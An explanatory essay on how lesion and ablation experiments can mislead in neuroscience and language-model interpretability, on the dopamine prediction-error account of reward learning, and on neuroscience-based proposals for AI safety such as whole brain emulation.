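Neuroscientists have long studied what a part of the brain does by damaging it or switching it off and observing what the animal can no longer do. They call permanent damage a lesion. Interpretability researchers use the same method, which they call ablation, when they silence part of a language model to see what changes. In both fields, the inference from damage to function can be wrong. A part may matter for reasons that have little to do with the task, or its loss may go unnoticed because other parts compensate. These errors can arise in any system whose parts affect one another, so lessons about lesions may apply to artificial networks even when the brain's mechanisms do not.

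### A microprocessor with a known design

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, the chip used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They chose a system that engineers understand completely, whereas the builders of simulated cortex do not fully understand theirs. Other researchers had photographed the chip and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches), so Jonas and Kording could simulate every transistor while the chip ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

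Jonas and Kording "lesioned" one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Of these lesions, 1,565 had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

The chip's transistors form general-purpose circuits, such as adders, and the games differ in the program stored in memory. Someone who didn't know the design might wrongly conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong. A fault will stop only Donkey Kong if only that game needs the affected operation before its first picture, even if the other games need it a second later. Forcing a transistor on can also send a false signal to the rest of the chip, so a game can fail even if it doesn't depend on what the transistor normally does.

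Recordings from the chip were also misleading. Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by its tuning curve, which shows how its firing changes with some feature of the world. Jonas and Kording treated a transistor's switch from off to on as a spike and plotted each transistor's activity against the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but the five they examined had no direct role in setting it. The tuning probably arose because both brightness and activity changed between stages of the game.

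Other methods were partly right. One tested whether past activity in one region of the chip helped to predict activity in another. It correctly indicated that the registers, which store numbers, influence the accumulator, which holds results. But when the chip ran Pitfall, the method missed the influence in the other direction, and when it ran Donkey Kong, the method linked two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently. Without knowing the chip's design, nobody could have told the correct results from the wrong ones.

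### How far the comparison goes

Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect methods that fail on the 6502 to be more informative about brains. They acknowledge the objection that a brain is not a processor. A small team designed the 6502 in a few years, whereas brains evolved, and neurons are noisy and have far more inputs than transistors. But they argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, because it has one type of transistor and no randomness, and they could record all of it.

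The reply doesn't address an important difference between processors and networks that learn. Engineers build a processor to run any program, so the game can change without any change to the transistors. Learning in a brain or an artificial network changes the connections, so parts can become specialised for a task. A lesion may then reveal a real specialisation, so we can't infer the proportion of misleading lesions in brains from the proportion in the chip. The study does show that a selective deficit is not enough to prove specialisation, because the chip has selective deficits but no transistors specialised for a game.

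The chip also has little redundancy, since 44% of its transistors were essential to all three games. Brains and language models can often compensate for a lost part, so a lesion may also make that part look less important than it is.

### Silencing a brain region briefly or permanently

In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues compared temporary and permanent loss of a brain region in zebra finches. An adult male sings a learned song that hardly varies. A region called HVC controls the song's timing and receives input from a smaller region called Nif. When the researchers silenced Nif with a drug, the birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were severely degraded and resembled the babbling of young birds. Injecting the same dose just above Nif had no such effect.

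The team also permanently destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five other birds. These birds' songs were close to normal when they began singing again two days later, even though the earlier result looks like good evidence that Nif helps to produce the song. They had not sung in between, so they couldn't have relearned the song by practising.

To see what happened in those two days, the team recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. HVC's activity dropped immediately and its pattern during song changed. Both gradually recovered, and the song was reliably normal by the second day. Removing Nif had disrupted HVC, which then adjusted to the missing input. In a computer model, letting HVC's neurons become easier to excite was enough to restore the song, although other mechanisms could restore it in the bird.

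The effect of silencing Nif therefore overstates what Nif itself contributes to an adult bird's song. Otchy and colleagues call its role "permissive", meaning that HVC normally needs Nif's input to work but gets no essential information about the song from it. Nif may have an "instructive" role, meaning that it supplies such information, when a young bird is learning to sing.

The same team found a similar result in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing the motor cortex ruined the timing, but rats tested five to ten days after a permanent lesion performed well.

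The size of the disturbance may also matter. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* reports that disturbing Nif's connections to HVC with 200-millisecond pulses of light had no significant effect on the song of four birds, although the light had changed HVC's activity in anaesthetised birds.

Recovery after a lesion can also mislead, because another part may have taken over the lost function. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, describes two brain areas that can each trigger quick eye movements in monkeys. Destroying either causes only a temporary deficit, but destroying both causes a lasting one. An experimenter who destroyed only one area might conclude that it was unimportant.

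### Compensation in language models

A language model's weights stay the same during an ablation, so the model doesn't recover over several days as HVC does. It can still compensate immediately, because later components respond to the output of earlier ones.

The standard example involves attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to the current position. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the language model GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the margin between the model's scores for the correct name and the other name. Three "name-mover" heads help to produce the correct name, but removing all three changed the original margin of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight "backup" heads made up for most of the loss. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage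 as the sum of the individual effects.

Such compensation is common. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that removing one attention layer causes another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and so might have made the models robust to missing parts.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much models compensate on ordinary text when a single attention head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. This self-repair appeared in models from several families. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

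Part of the repair comes from simple arithmetic. Before producing its scores, a model divides its internal activity by a number that reflects the activity's overall size. Removing a head usually makes this number smaller, which enlarges everything that remains. If $s$ is the original score, $d$ is what the head added to it, and $q$ is the old divisor divided by the new one, the score changes by

$$(q - 1)\,s - q\,d$$

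With $s = 10$, $d = 0.5$ and $q = 1.02$, the score changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5 even if no later component responds. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect.

Another part of the self-repair comes from components that were already offsetting some of the head's effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron, responding to the head, subtracts 0.7. Removing the head removes both effects, so the score falls by only 0.3. The neuron has stopped subtracting, which can look like compensation for the missing head. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), two heads that lower the predicted name's score accounted for 39% of the self-repair in the "Mary and John" task.

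### Why zeroing, averaging and resampling disagree

To remove a component, researchers replace its output with another value. Zero is the simplest choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. Researchers can also use the component's average output, or resample by using its output on a different text. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zeroing removes both a component's average signal and its variation from text to text, while averaging removes only the variation.

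Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these choices on one scale. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. If such a neuron has the value $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$, replacing its value with $v$ gives a "dose" of

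$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

Suppose the neuron's value is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. A dose of 1 leaves these values unchanged, a dose of 0 removes the difference between them, and a dose of −1 reverses its sign.

| Replacement | Value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Average of the pair | 4 | 0 | 0 |
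| Value from another true statement | 6 | 1 | −1 |
| Value from another false statement | 2 | −1 | 1 |

In this example, zeroing more than reverses the neuron's signal on the true statement and strengthens it on the false one. Resampling either changes nothing or reverses the signal, depending on which statement the value comes from. Averaging works well here, but researchers usually average over many statements, and that average may be far from the midpoint of a particular pair. In GPT-2 Small, averaging took one name-mover head outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of prompt pairs, and took another outside it on 8%.

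The choice of lesion method doesn't always change the conclusion. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 Small, *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that the same component ranked first whether researchers swapped, zeroed or averaged outputs, although the effect sizes differed.

### Backups that switch on or were active all along

Ahmad and colleagues then varied the dose gradually and measured how much each later component supported the correct verdict. Between −1 and 1, the contribution of most components followed a straight line:

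$$E = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is the component's contribution at a dose of zero, and $\gamma$ is how strongly that contribution depends on the dose. If own is 0.2 and $\gamma$ is −0.5, the component's contribution in the normal model is $E = -0.3$, which works against the correct verdict. Its contribution is 0.2 at a dose of 0 and 0.7 at a dose of −1. An experimenter who compared only the normal and ablated models would see the component switch from working against the correct verdict to supporting it, even though $\gamma$ stayed the same.

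Of 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at two doses in between. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is mostly the release of opposition already present before the ablation. In the "Mary and John" task, seven of the ten later heads they could test followed the line, all with negative slopes.

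Gong and colleagues instead describe the backups as dormant until the name-movers fail. They look for heads whose effect grows after the name-movers are removed. Their method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. But this result doesn't settle the dispute, because an opposing head could also become more important after the removal if its opposition weakened.

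The gradual response is better evidence, since a switch should produce no change until the dose falls far enough. For the seven heads, it favours the account given by Ahmad and colleagues. But two of the other three heads, both known backups, barely responded, and Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal of only two name-movers, while Gong and colleagues removed three. Some true backups may therefore exist, as Ahmad and colleagues accept.

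### From an effect to a role

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, use cases from both fields to propose rules for drawing conclusions from such experiments. They begin with a general warning that every result depends on how researchers measured it, then give five principles:

1. Treat the choice of what to study, such as neurons, features or circuits, as a hypothesis.
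2. Distinguish information that a system represents from information that it uses.
3. Distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does.
4. Find out how the components depend on one another.
5. Check which parts of the explanation stay the same across conditions and copies of the system, and revise the first choice if necessary.

A small network shows why the second principle is needed. Suppose it reports whether a number is even. One unit has the value 1 for even numbers, another has the value 1 for numbers above 50, and the output depends only on the first. A researcher could train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity, to identify numbers above 50 with perfect accuracy. But the network doesn't use this information, so setting the second unit to zero would never change its answer.

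Hu and colleagues cite similar findings in real systems. Researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of these signals predict how people categorise it. Language models also represent linguistic properties that their task doesn't require.

To illustrate the third principle, suppose a network's output is $g \times x$, where $x$ is the number it should output and $g$ is always 1. If $x$ is 3, setting either component to zero changes the output from 3 to 0, so both matter. We can tell them apart by replacing each with its value on another input, where $x$ is 7. Replacing $x$ changes the output to 7, but replacing $g$ leaves it at 3 because $g$ is 1 on both inputs. This shows that only $x$ carries the answer, although the network needs $g$ to output it.

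Nif's role in adult song is like that of $g$, at least until HVC adjusts. The neurons in Yavuz's capital-city experiment play a similar role, since zeroing them had a large effect but substituting their values from other questions did not. The substitution test isn't conclusive, though, because $g$ might vary on untested inputs. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component is supposed to perform, then predicting which later quantities should change and which should not.

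An experiment on mice illustrates the fourth principle. A region on each side of the brain maintains a pattern of activity while a mouse waits to make a movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its pattern soon returned, but when they silenced both, the pattern did not return before the wait ended. This suggests that each side can maintain the pattern and help restore it in the other.

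The principles are sensible, though neuroscientists have known most of them for decades. Hu and colleagues support them with published examples but don't test whether researchers who follow them make fewer mistakes.

### What full access does not fix

These rules are much easier to apply to an artificial network. Otchy and colleagues tried to destroy Nif while recording from HVC in 11 birds and succeeded in only four. An ablation in a language model always hits the chosen component, and researchers can repeat it exactly and choose how much to ablate. They can also remove a component together with its suspected backups. In a small enough model they can test every connection, as Dhawan did with the classes of connection in the fly model.

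But Jonas and Kording had the same access to their chip and still got misleading results. One problem is that a component's effect depends on what the other components are doing. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual measure of one component's effect also includes these interactions. In the "Mary and John" circuit, the interactions made some components look more important than they were and hid others completely. Changing the formula or grouping the components differently doesn't always fix this.

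Ablation may also put a network into a state that no real text would produce. Rushing and Nanda warn that some apparent self-repair may be an uninteresting result of this. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) proposes a useful check, which is to measure how much other disturbances of the same size in the same place change the output. Gong and colleagues made a similar comparison by removing 16 other sets of three heads, chosen to do about as much damage as removing the name-movers. When these sets were removed instead, their method failed to identify the known backups, so its earlier success had depended on which heads were missing and not just on the amount of damage.

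Even a well-controlled ablation may not show where to make a change. *Size-Matched Nulls* cites an earlier finding that tracing a fact to one layer of a language model doesn't show which layer to edit to change that fact.

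## Dopamine as a prediction error in reward learning

Neuroscientists have a precise proposal, drawn partly from computer science, for how animals learn from reward. They propose that certain neurons release more or less of a chemical called dopamine to signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it received. Engineers train some artificial agents with the same kind of signal, so the brain and these agents can be compared using the same equation.

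### Temporal-difference learning

Learning in animals seems to depend on surprise, not just on two events occurring together. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and an experimenter then plays a sound with the light before giving the food, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. The light already predicted the food, so the food was no surprise. Psychologists call this effect blocking.

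Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, describe how this idea moved between fields. The Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972 made learning proportional to the gap between expected and actual outcomes, but it had no representation of time within a trial. In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto removed this limit with temporal-difference (TD) learning, which compares predictions made at successive moments. The error is

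$$\delta = r + \gamma V_{next} - V_{now}$$

Here $r$ is the reward at this step. The value $V_{now}$ is the total future reward that the learner predicts now, and $V_{next}$ is its prediction one step later. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. After each step, the learner adds a fraction of $\delta$, set by the learning rate, to $V_{now}$. It can learn before the reward arrives, because a sudden rise in its prediction also produces a positive error.

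Suppose a cue appears at an unpredictable moment and a reward of 1 follows. Let $\gamma$ be 1 and the learning rate 0.5. The value before the cue stays at 0 because nothing predicts the cue.

| Trial | Value of the cue | Error when the cue appears | Error when the reward arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The error moves from the reward to the cue. If the experimenter leaves out the reward on the third trial, the final error is 0 + 0 − 0.75 = −0.75, and the cue's value drops to 0.375. The equation also accounts for blocking, because once the light's value is close to 1, the food produces almost no error, so the rat learns almost nothing about the sound.

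### The recordings from monkeys

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared this error with recordings from dopamine neurons in the midbrain of monkeys. In one task, a monkey received a drop of juice if it touched a lever when a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst after the juice. After several days, they fired at the light instead and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing rate fell well below normal when the juice should have arrived.

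This matches the errors of 1, 0.75 and −0.75 in the example. The dip is the strongest evidence for a prediction error, because it came more than a second after the light, when nothing happened. A neuron that responded only to pleasant events would not have dipped then.

Each of these responses occurred in 55 to 80% of the neurons. New objects caused such bursts for the first few presentations, but puffs of air to the hand and drops of salt water did not.

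The recordings alone do not show that the signal causes learning. In a 2013 experiment described by Dudhabhate and Costa, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested whether it does by stimulating dopamine neurons in rats during a blocking task. The rats learned about the added cue, as they should if the stimulation supplied the missing error. Other experimenters found that briefly inhibiting the neurons had the effect of a negative error.

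Schultz and colleagues pointed out that the error is a single number that does not specify which reward was better than expected, so an animal that relied on it alone might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. They also noted that their model needed some way to represent the time since the light came on. Although they knew almost nothing about how a brain would do this, they gave each moment after the light its own adjustable weight, and much of the later dispute is about that choice.

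### A spread of predictions

In ordinary TD learning, the value settles at the average reward. AI researchers found that game-playing agents often did much better when they learned the whole range of possible rewards, an approach called distributional reinforcement learning. One way to do this is to keep many predictions and vary how much each one changes after good and bad surprises.

Suppose rewards of 0, 5 and 10 are equally likely. A prediction that gives equal weight to positive and negative errors settles at 5, the average. One that gives positive errors three times as much weight settles at 7, because its upward and downward adjustments then cancel:

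$$3(10 - 7) = (7 - 0) + (7 - 5)$$

A predictor that gives negative errors three times as much weight as positive ones settles at 3. A reward of 5 therefore produces a negative error for the optimistic prediction, a positive error for the pessimistic one and no error for the one in the middle.

Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, looked for this pattern in existing recordings from mice. In one task, the mice received one of seven amounts of water, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, chosen at random. When the reward was 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 dopamine neurons fired significantly above baseline and 10 significantly below. The standard theory predicts that all of them respond in the same direction.

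Noise could produce some differences between neurons, so Dabney and colleagues split each neuron's trials in half. The reward size at which a neuron switched from a negative to a positive response had a correlation of 0.58 between the two halves. Neurons that responded more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones also tended to switch at larger rewards, as the theory requires.

In a second task, odours signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. In 10 of 31 neurons, the response to the 50% odour was significantly closer to the 90% response than it was in the average neuron, and in 9 it was significantly closer to the 10% response. Chance would have produced about three such neurons in total. Most neurons came from different recording sessions, so a mouse's changing expectations might have made the neurons appear to differ. However, neurons recorded at the same time in one mouse also differed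 in this way.

Several later studies support the idea:

- *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) found similar optimistic and pessimistic neurons in the cortex of monkeys. The neurons also differed in how quickly they learned from good and bad surprises.
- Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, studied the striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine. According to AZoLifeSciences' *How the Brain Uses Reinforcement Learning Beyond Just Mean Rewards* (2025), they identified a circuit in mice that tracks how much rewards vary. SensorimotorAI's *RL Debates 4* (2025), a summary of a talk by Lowet, describes the evidence as causal.

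A circuit that tracks variability must represent more than the average reward, but not necessarily the full range of rewards. The mechanism behind the asymmetry is also uncertain. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* shows that it could come from neurons that encode rewards on a normalised scale, with different settings in each neuron. This would make separate learning rates for good and bad surprises unnecessary.

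### Looking back from the reward

*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct challenge to TD learning. It proposes that when a reward arrives, an animal checks whether the cue preceded it more often than chance would predict, and that animals rely on this more than on tracking how often a reward follows a cue. On this account, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning.

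The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose a cue appears ten times and a reward follows each time, but the animal also gets 30 rewards without any cue. The cue still predicts a reward 100% of the time, while only 25% of rewards have a cue before them.

Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests in mice, measuring dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, the part of the striatum where support for TD learning had been strongest. In the simplest test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random intervals, on average every 12 seconds. The first drops should have been the most surprising, so a prediction error should have shrunk slightly over time. Instead, the dopamine response grew. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they did not need time to learn that they liked it.

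Another test was whether the prediction error travels backwards from the reward to the cue during training, as it should if every moment between them has its own value. Jeong and colleagues saw the response to the cue grow but no bump of activity travelling towards it, although Amo and colleagues had reported a gradual shift that same year. In a third test, Jeong and colleagues trained mice on two cues followed by a reward and suppressed dopamine neurons from the second cue until the reward. Their TD model predicted that the mice would learn nothing, but every mouse learned the task.

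Jeong and colleagues concede that the predictions of TD learning depend on which moments and situations the animal treats as separate states, and that a theorist is free to choose these. They therefore reject TD learning only with the usual choices. This freedom is also a problem for TD learning, since a theory that can fit any recording after a suitable choice of states explains very little.

TD learning's prediction about the 30 extra rewards depends on which period the model covers. It predicts no change in the response to the cue if it covers only the time between cue and reward. But if the waiting period before the cue also has a value, the extra rewards raise that value, so the cue adds less to what the animal already expects and should produce a smaller error. When Jeong and colleagues added the extra rewards, the response to the cue did fall.

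Qian and colleagues later tested the two accounts against each other. They found that extra rewards without a cue weakened the original association more than extra rewards with a different cue, and argued that this favours forward prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) replies that mice may treat two cues for the same reward as alike. If they do, then when some cue precedes every reward, looking back from rewards to cues would still support the general rule that a cue comes before a reward, which would protect the original association.

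Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) studied the speed of learning in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*. They trained mice to associate a short tone with sugar water, with either 60 or 600 seconds between trials.

| Time between trials | Trials before mice licked at the tone | Trials before dopamine responded to the tone |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 94 | 36 |
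| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 3.6 |

Mice whose trials were spaced ten times further apart needed about a tenth as many trials to learn, so both groups took roughly the same total time. TD models usually treat the learning rate as a free parameter. A modeller could fit both groups by choosing a different rate for each, but the equation doesn't explain why the rates should differ by a factor of ten. Burke and colleagues show that a model in which rewards trigger looking back at earlier events predicts this difference.

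### Movement, action and learning without reward

Dopamine signals that don't seem to be about value also challenge the prediction-error account. Dudhabhate and Costa report that dopamine neurons differ in their genes, in where they send their axons and in what they respond to, and that some track an animal's movements. Dopamine activity most clearly resembles a prediction error in neurons that project to the nucleus accumbens. Even this activity is hard to interpret, because animals usually act more readily when they expect more reward. Dudman notes in *Dissociable contributions of phasic dopamine activity to reward and prediction* that responses to a cue correlate with both the expected value and the action of seeking the reward.

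In 2013 researchers found that dopamine can rise steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, when the prediction error should be zero. Defenders of TD learning reply that the animal's estimate of value may rise by larger and larger amounts near the goal. If the estimates at successive steps are 1, 2, 4 and 8 and $\gamma$ is 1, the errors are 1, 2 and 4, which form a ramp. But ordinary TD learning would gradually correct such errors, so defenders must also explain why they persist.

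Dopamine neurons can also respond when one reward replaces another of similar value, even though the equation gives an error of zero in that case. Some theorists have extended the model to include several value functions, each for a different feature of the world. Different neurons could then signal different errors, including some that look like responses to movement.

Learning without any reward is harder to explain with a reward prediction error. In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) presented a cue after the reward, and animals still associated the two. Inhibiting dopamine neurons at the transition from reward to cue abolished these associations. Seitz and colleagues conclude that dopamine is a general teaching signal and not specifically a value signal. On this view, dopamine still signals a prediction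 error, but the prediction need not be about reward.

As of May 2026, Dudhabhate and Costa expected researchers either to improve the TD account significantly or to abandon it. The recordings that inspired it are among the most replicated findings in neuroscience, so any replacement has to reproduce them. Jeong and colleagues show that their model reproduces the results of many classic experiments in simulation, so those experiments no longer support only TD learning.

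### A circuit that compares successive values

The best recent support for TD learning comes from studies of neural circuits. The striatum has two main types of neuron, one with D1 dopamine receptors and the other with D2. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) used light to activate D1 neurons in the nucleus accumbens of mice that had not been trained on any task. They tried seven patterns of stimulation, including steady, ramping up and ramping down.

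If the D1 neurons represent value, dopamine neurons should respond to changes in D1 activity, and they did. Dopamine rose when stimulation began and fell when it ended. During steady stimulation it settled slightly below its baseline, as the equation predicts when $\gamma$ is less than 1. For example, with a constant value of 1 and $\gamma$ of 0.9, the error is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 at every step.

The conversion worked like a filter that adds the most recent input and subtracts slightly earlier input. The balance between the addition and the subtraction determines $\gamma$, which Campbell and colleagues estimated at 0.53 per second. At that rate, a reward two seconds away is worth 28% of an immediate one. An earlier study of mice doing a task gave 0.56, but another gave about 0.9.

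These experiments show that the circuit can calculate a temporal difference, but because the stimulation was artificial, they don't show that it does so in every kind of learning. In a task with real water rewards, silencing this part of the striatum made dopamine neurons respond more to expected rewards and less to the cue, which suggests that this region supplies a prediction. In The Transmitter's *Reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, Costa says that reward learning "doesn't necessarily involve higher-order computation".

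### What receptors and drugs add

The equation gives the size of the error but not how neurons deliver or use it. When Campbell and colleagues repeatedly followed an odour with a burst of dopamine, D1 neurons came to respond more strongly to the odour, while D2 neurons did not. In *Learning dynamically regulates stimulus discrimination of ventral striatal D1 receptor expressing neurons*, Daw, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference as mice learned which cues led to reward.

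D2 neurons may learn mainly from outcomes that are worse than expected. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* describes models in which D1 neurons develop optimistic values and D2 neurons develop pessimistic ones. In these models, the two types together carry information about the range of rewards, which would give distributional learning a physical basis.

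*Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* (2025) tries to solve a problem with how D2 neurons learn in the part of the striatum that selects actions. These neurons suppress actions, and a drop in dopamine strengthens the inputs of those that are active. Suppose an animal presses a lever and gets no reward. The neurons that suppress pressing were presumably quiet, or it would not have pressed, so the drop in dopamine would strengthen the inputs of neurons that suppress the alternatives and make another press more likely. The problem disappears if the neurons that suppress the chosen action become active after the animal chooses it. This problem does not arise in the TD equation, which has no separate cells for promoting and suppressing an action.

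Biophysical detail is also necessary for understanding drugs. Schultz and colleagues note that cocaine and amphetamine prolong dopamine's effect on other neurons. One theory of addiction builds on this and treats the drug as a source of prediction errors that learning cannot remove. With an ordinary reward of 1, a cue's value levels off at 1. But if a drug guarantees an error of at least 1 however high the prediction is, then with a learning rate of 0.5 the cue's value rises by at least 0.5 each time, without limit. Another theory attributes some symptoms of schizophrenia to misplaced prediction errors that link unrelated events. Dudhabhate and Costa stress that both theories are contested. Testing them requires knowing where and for how long a drug acts, which the equation leaves out.

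### Agents that learn from the same error

The prediction-error account of learning also applies to an artificial agent trained by TD learning. No recordings are needed to establish this, because the programmer wrote the prediction, the error and the update rule into the training code. If such an agent fails to learn about a redundant cue, blocking is the correct explanation, even if Jeong and colleagues are right about mice. Facts about D1 receptors and cocaine do not carry over, because the agent's error is a number in a program, not a chemical that has to reach a cell.

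We can't infer from the shared equation whether an agent feels pleasure. Even rats seem to feel pleasure when their dopamine is disrupted. Moran (2026), in *When scientists disrupted dopamine in hungry rats, the animals still showed pleasure*, reports that the rats still showed signs of enjoying sweet food placed in their mouths but lost the drive to work for it.

That loss of drive suggests that dopamine also affects motivation directly. *Putting desire on a budget* (2012) separates dopamine's role in learning what is valuable from its role in acting on values already learned. The TD error describes only the learning role, so finding a TD error in an artificial agent is not evidence that the agent has a motive like hunger. A programmer chooses the agent's reward $r$, while an animal's rewards depend partly on innate drives.

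In the first stage of a language model's training, the error compares the probabilities the model assigned with the token that came next, and it includes no forecast of future reward. Later stages often use rewards. Some methods also train a value estimate, while others score each answer against other answers to the same prompt and have no equivalent of $V$. Even when training uses a TD error, the finished model need not calculate it when it answers a question.

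## Proposals to use brain science for AI safety

Some researchers hope that brain science can help make AI systems safe, since people cope well with surprises and often cooperate. Their proposals require very different kinds of knowledge, from a map of every synapse in a human brain to only an account of what a child finds rewarding.

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, reviewed eight such proposals in a "roadmap" for researchers and funders. They consider whether each would help with robustness (coping with unexpected inputs), specification (getting a system to do what people actually intend) or assurance (checking that it works as intended). They also use Marr's levels to sort most of the proposals, which gives roughly this division:

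| Proposal | What it requires from neuroscience |
|---|---|
| Detailed simulation of a whole brain | An implementation explanation covering cells, synapses and how they change |
| "Embodied digital twins", which copy an animal's brain activity and behaviour | Partly implementation, partly algorithm |
| "Digital twins" of the senses; training AI on brain recordings | The brain's representations |
| Cognitive architectures; training that retraces evolution; copying the brain's goals | The tasks and goals that shaped the brain |
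| Neuroscience methods for interpretability | Methods only |

Mineault and colleagues recommend working on all the levels, because it is hard to predict which properties of the brain matter for safety. They also point out that people wage wars and hold biases, so they would rather copy selected properties than a whole mind. A faithful simulation of a person would reproduce all of that person's properties, including the harmful ones.

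### Copying a whole brain

Whole brain emulation would mean scanning a person's brain and running a simulation that behaves as that person would. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave three reasons why this might be a relatively safe route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with a person's broad range of abilities. He argued that we have long experience of understanding humans, that an emulation should inherit human values, and that the huge scanning projects required would give us advance warning. Mineault and colleagues find flaws in all three reasons. They argue that an emulation running much faster than a person may be hard to understand, that human motives include aggression and a desire for power, and that crude early simulations could speed up work on better ones. But they add that emulation only has to be safer than the alternatives.

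The first obstacle is the cost of a connectome, the brain's wiring diagram. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that a mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for people to correct the computer's tracing of the neurons. Mineault and colleagues scale such figures up to $20–59 trillion for a human brain.

A newer method gives each neuron its own molecular "barcode", which could let software tell neighbouring cells apart. Mineault and colleagues say that if this made human correction unnecessary, a mouse connectome might cost $7 million after an initial $10 million for equipment. They think a human one could then cost less than $1 billion and be possible within ten years. Later estimates are higher. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts a human connectome at $100 billion, or a little over $1 per neuron,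 and projects that price for around 2030. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) estimates about $4 billion for the imaging alone, if researchers can combine the fastest microscopes with the best tissue preparation.

A wiring diagram also leaves out most of what the neurons do. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* describes a widening gap between how much wiring researchers can map and how much activity they can record. It suggests starting with animals that have fewer than a million neurons, where whole-brain recording is already feasible.

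How synapses change over hours and days may be the hardest part of the brain to model. Most current emulations keep their synapses fixed, so they can't learn or form memories. *Will whole brain emulation matter* points out that imaging methods with enough resolution to show a synapse destroy the tissue, so researchers can't follow the same synapse over time. The rules governing these changes also depend on chemistry that drugs, hormones and lack of sleep can alter. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might think coherently but gradually develop a different personality, as can happen to someone on long-term medication.

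This is a particular problem for the safety argument, since emulation is supposed to be safe because it preserves a trusted person's values. Whittington and Dorrell suspect that molecular signalling inside cells rarely affects which algorithm a brain uses. Even if they are right, such signalling affects mood and judgement, so a model could have the right algorithm for navigation or memory and still fail to preserve the person's values.

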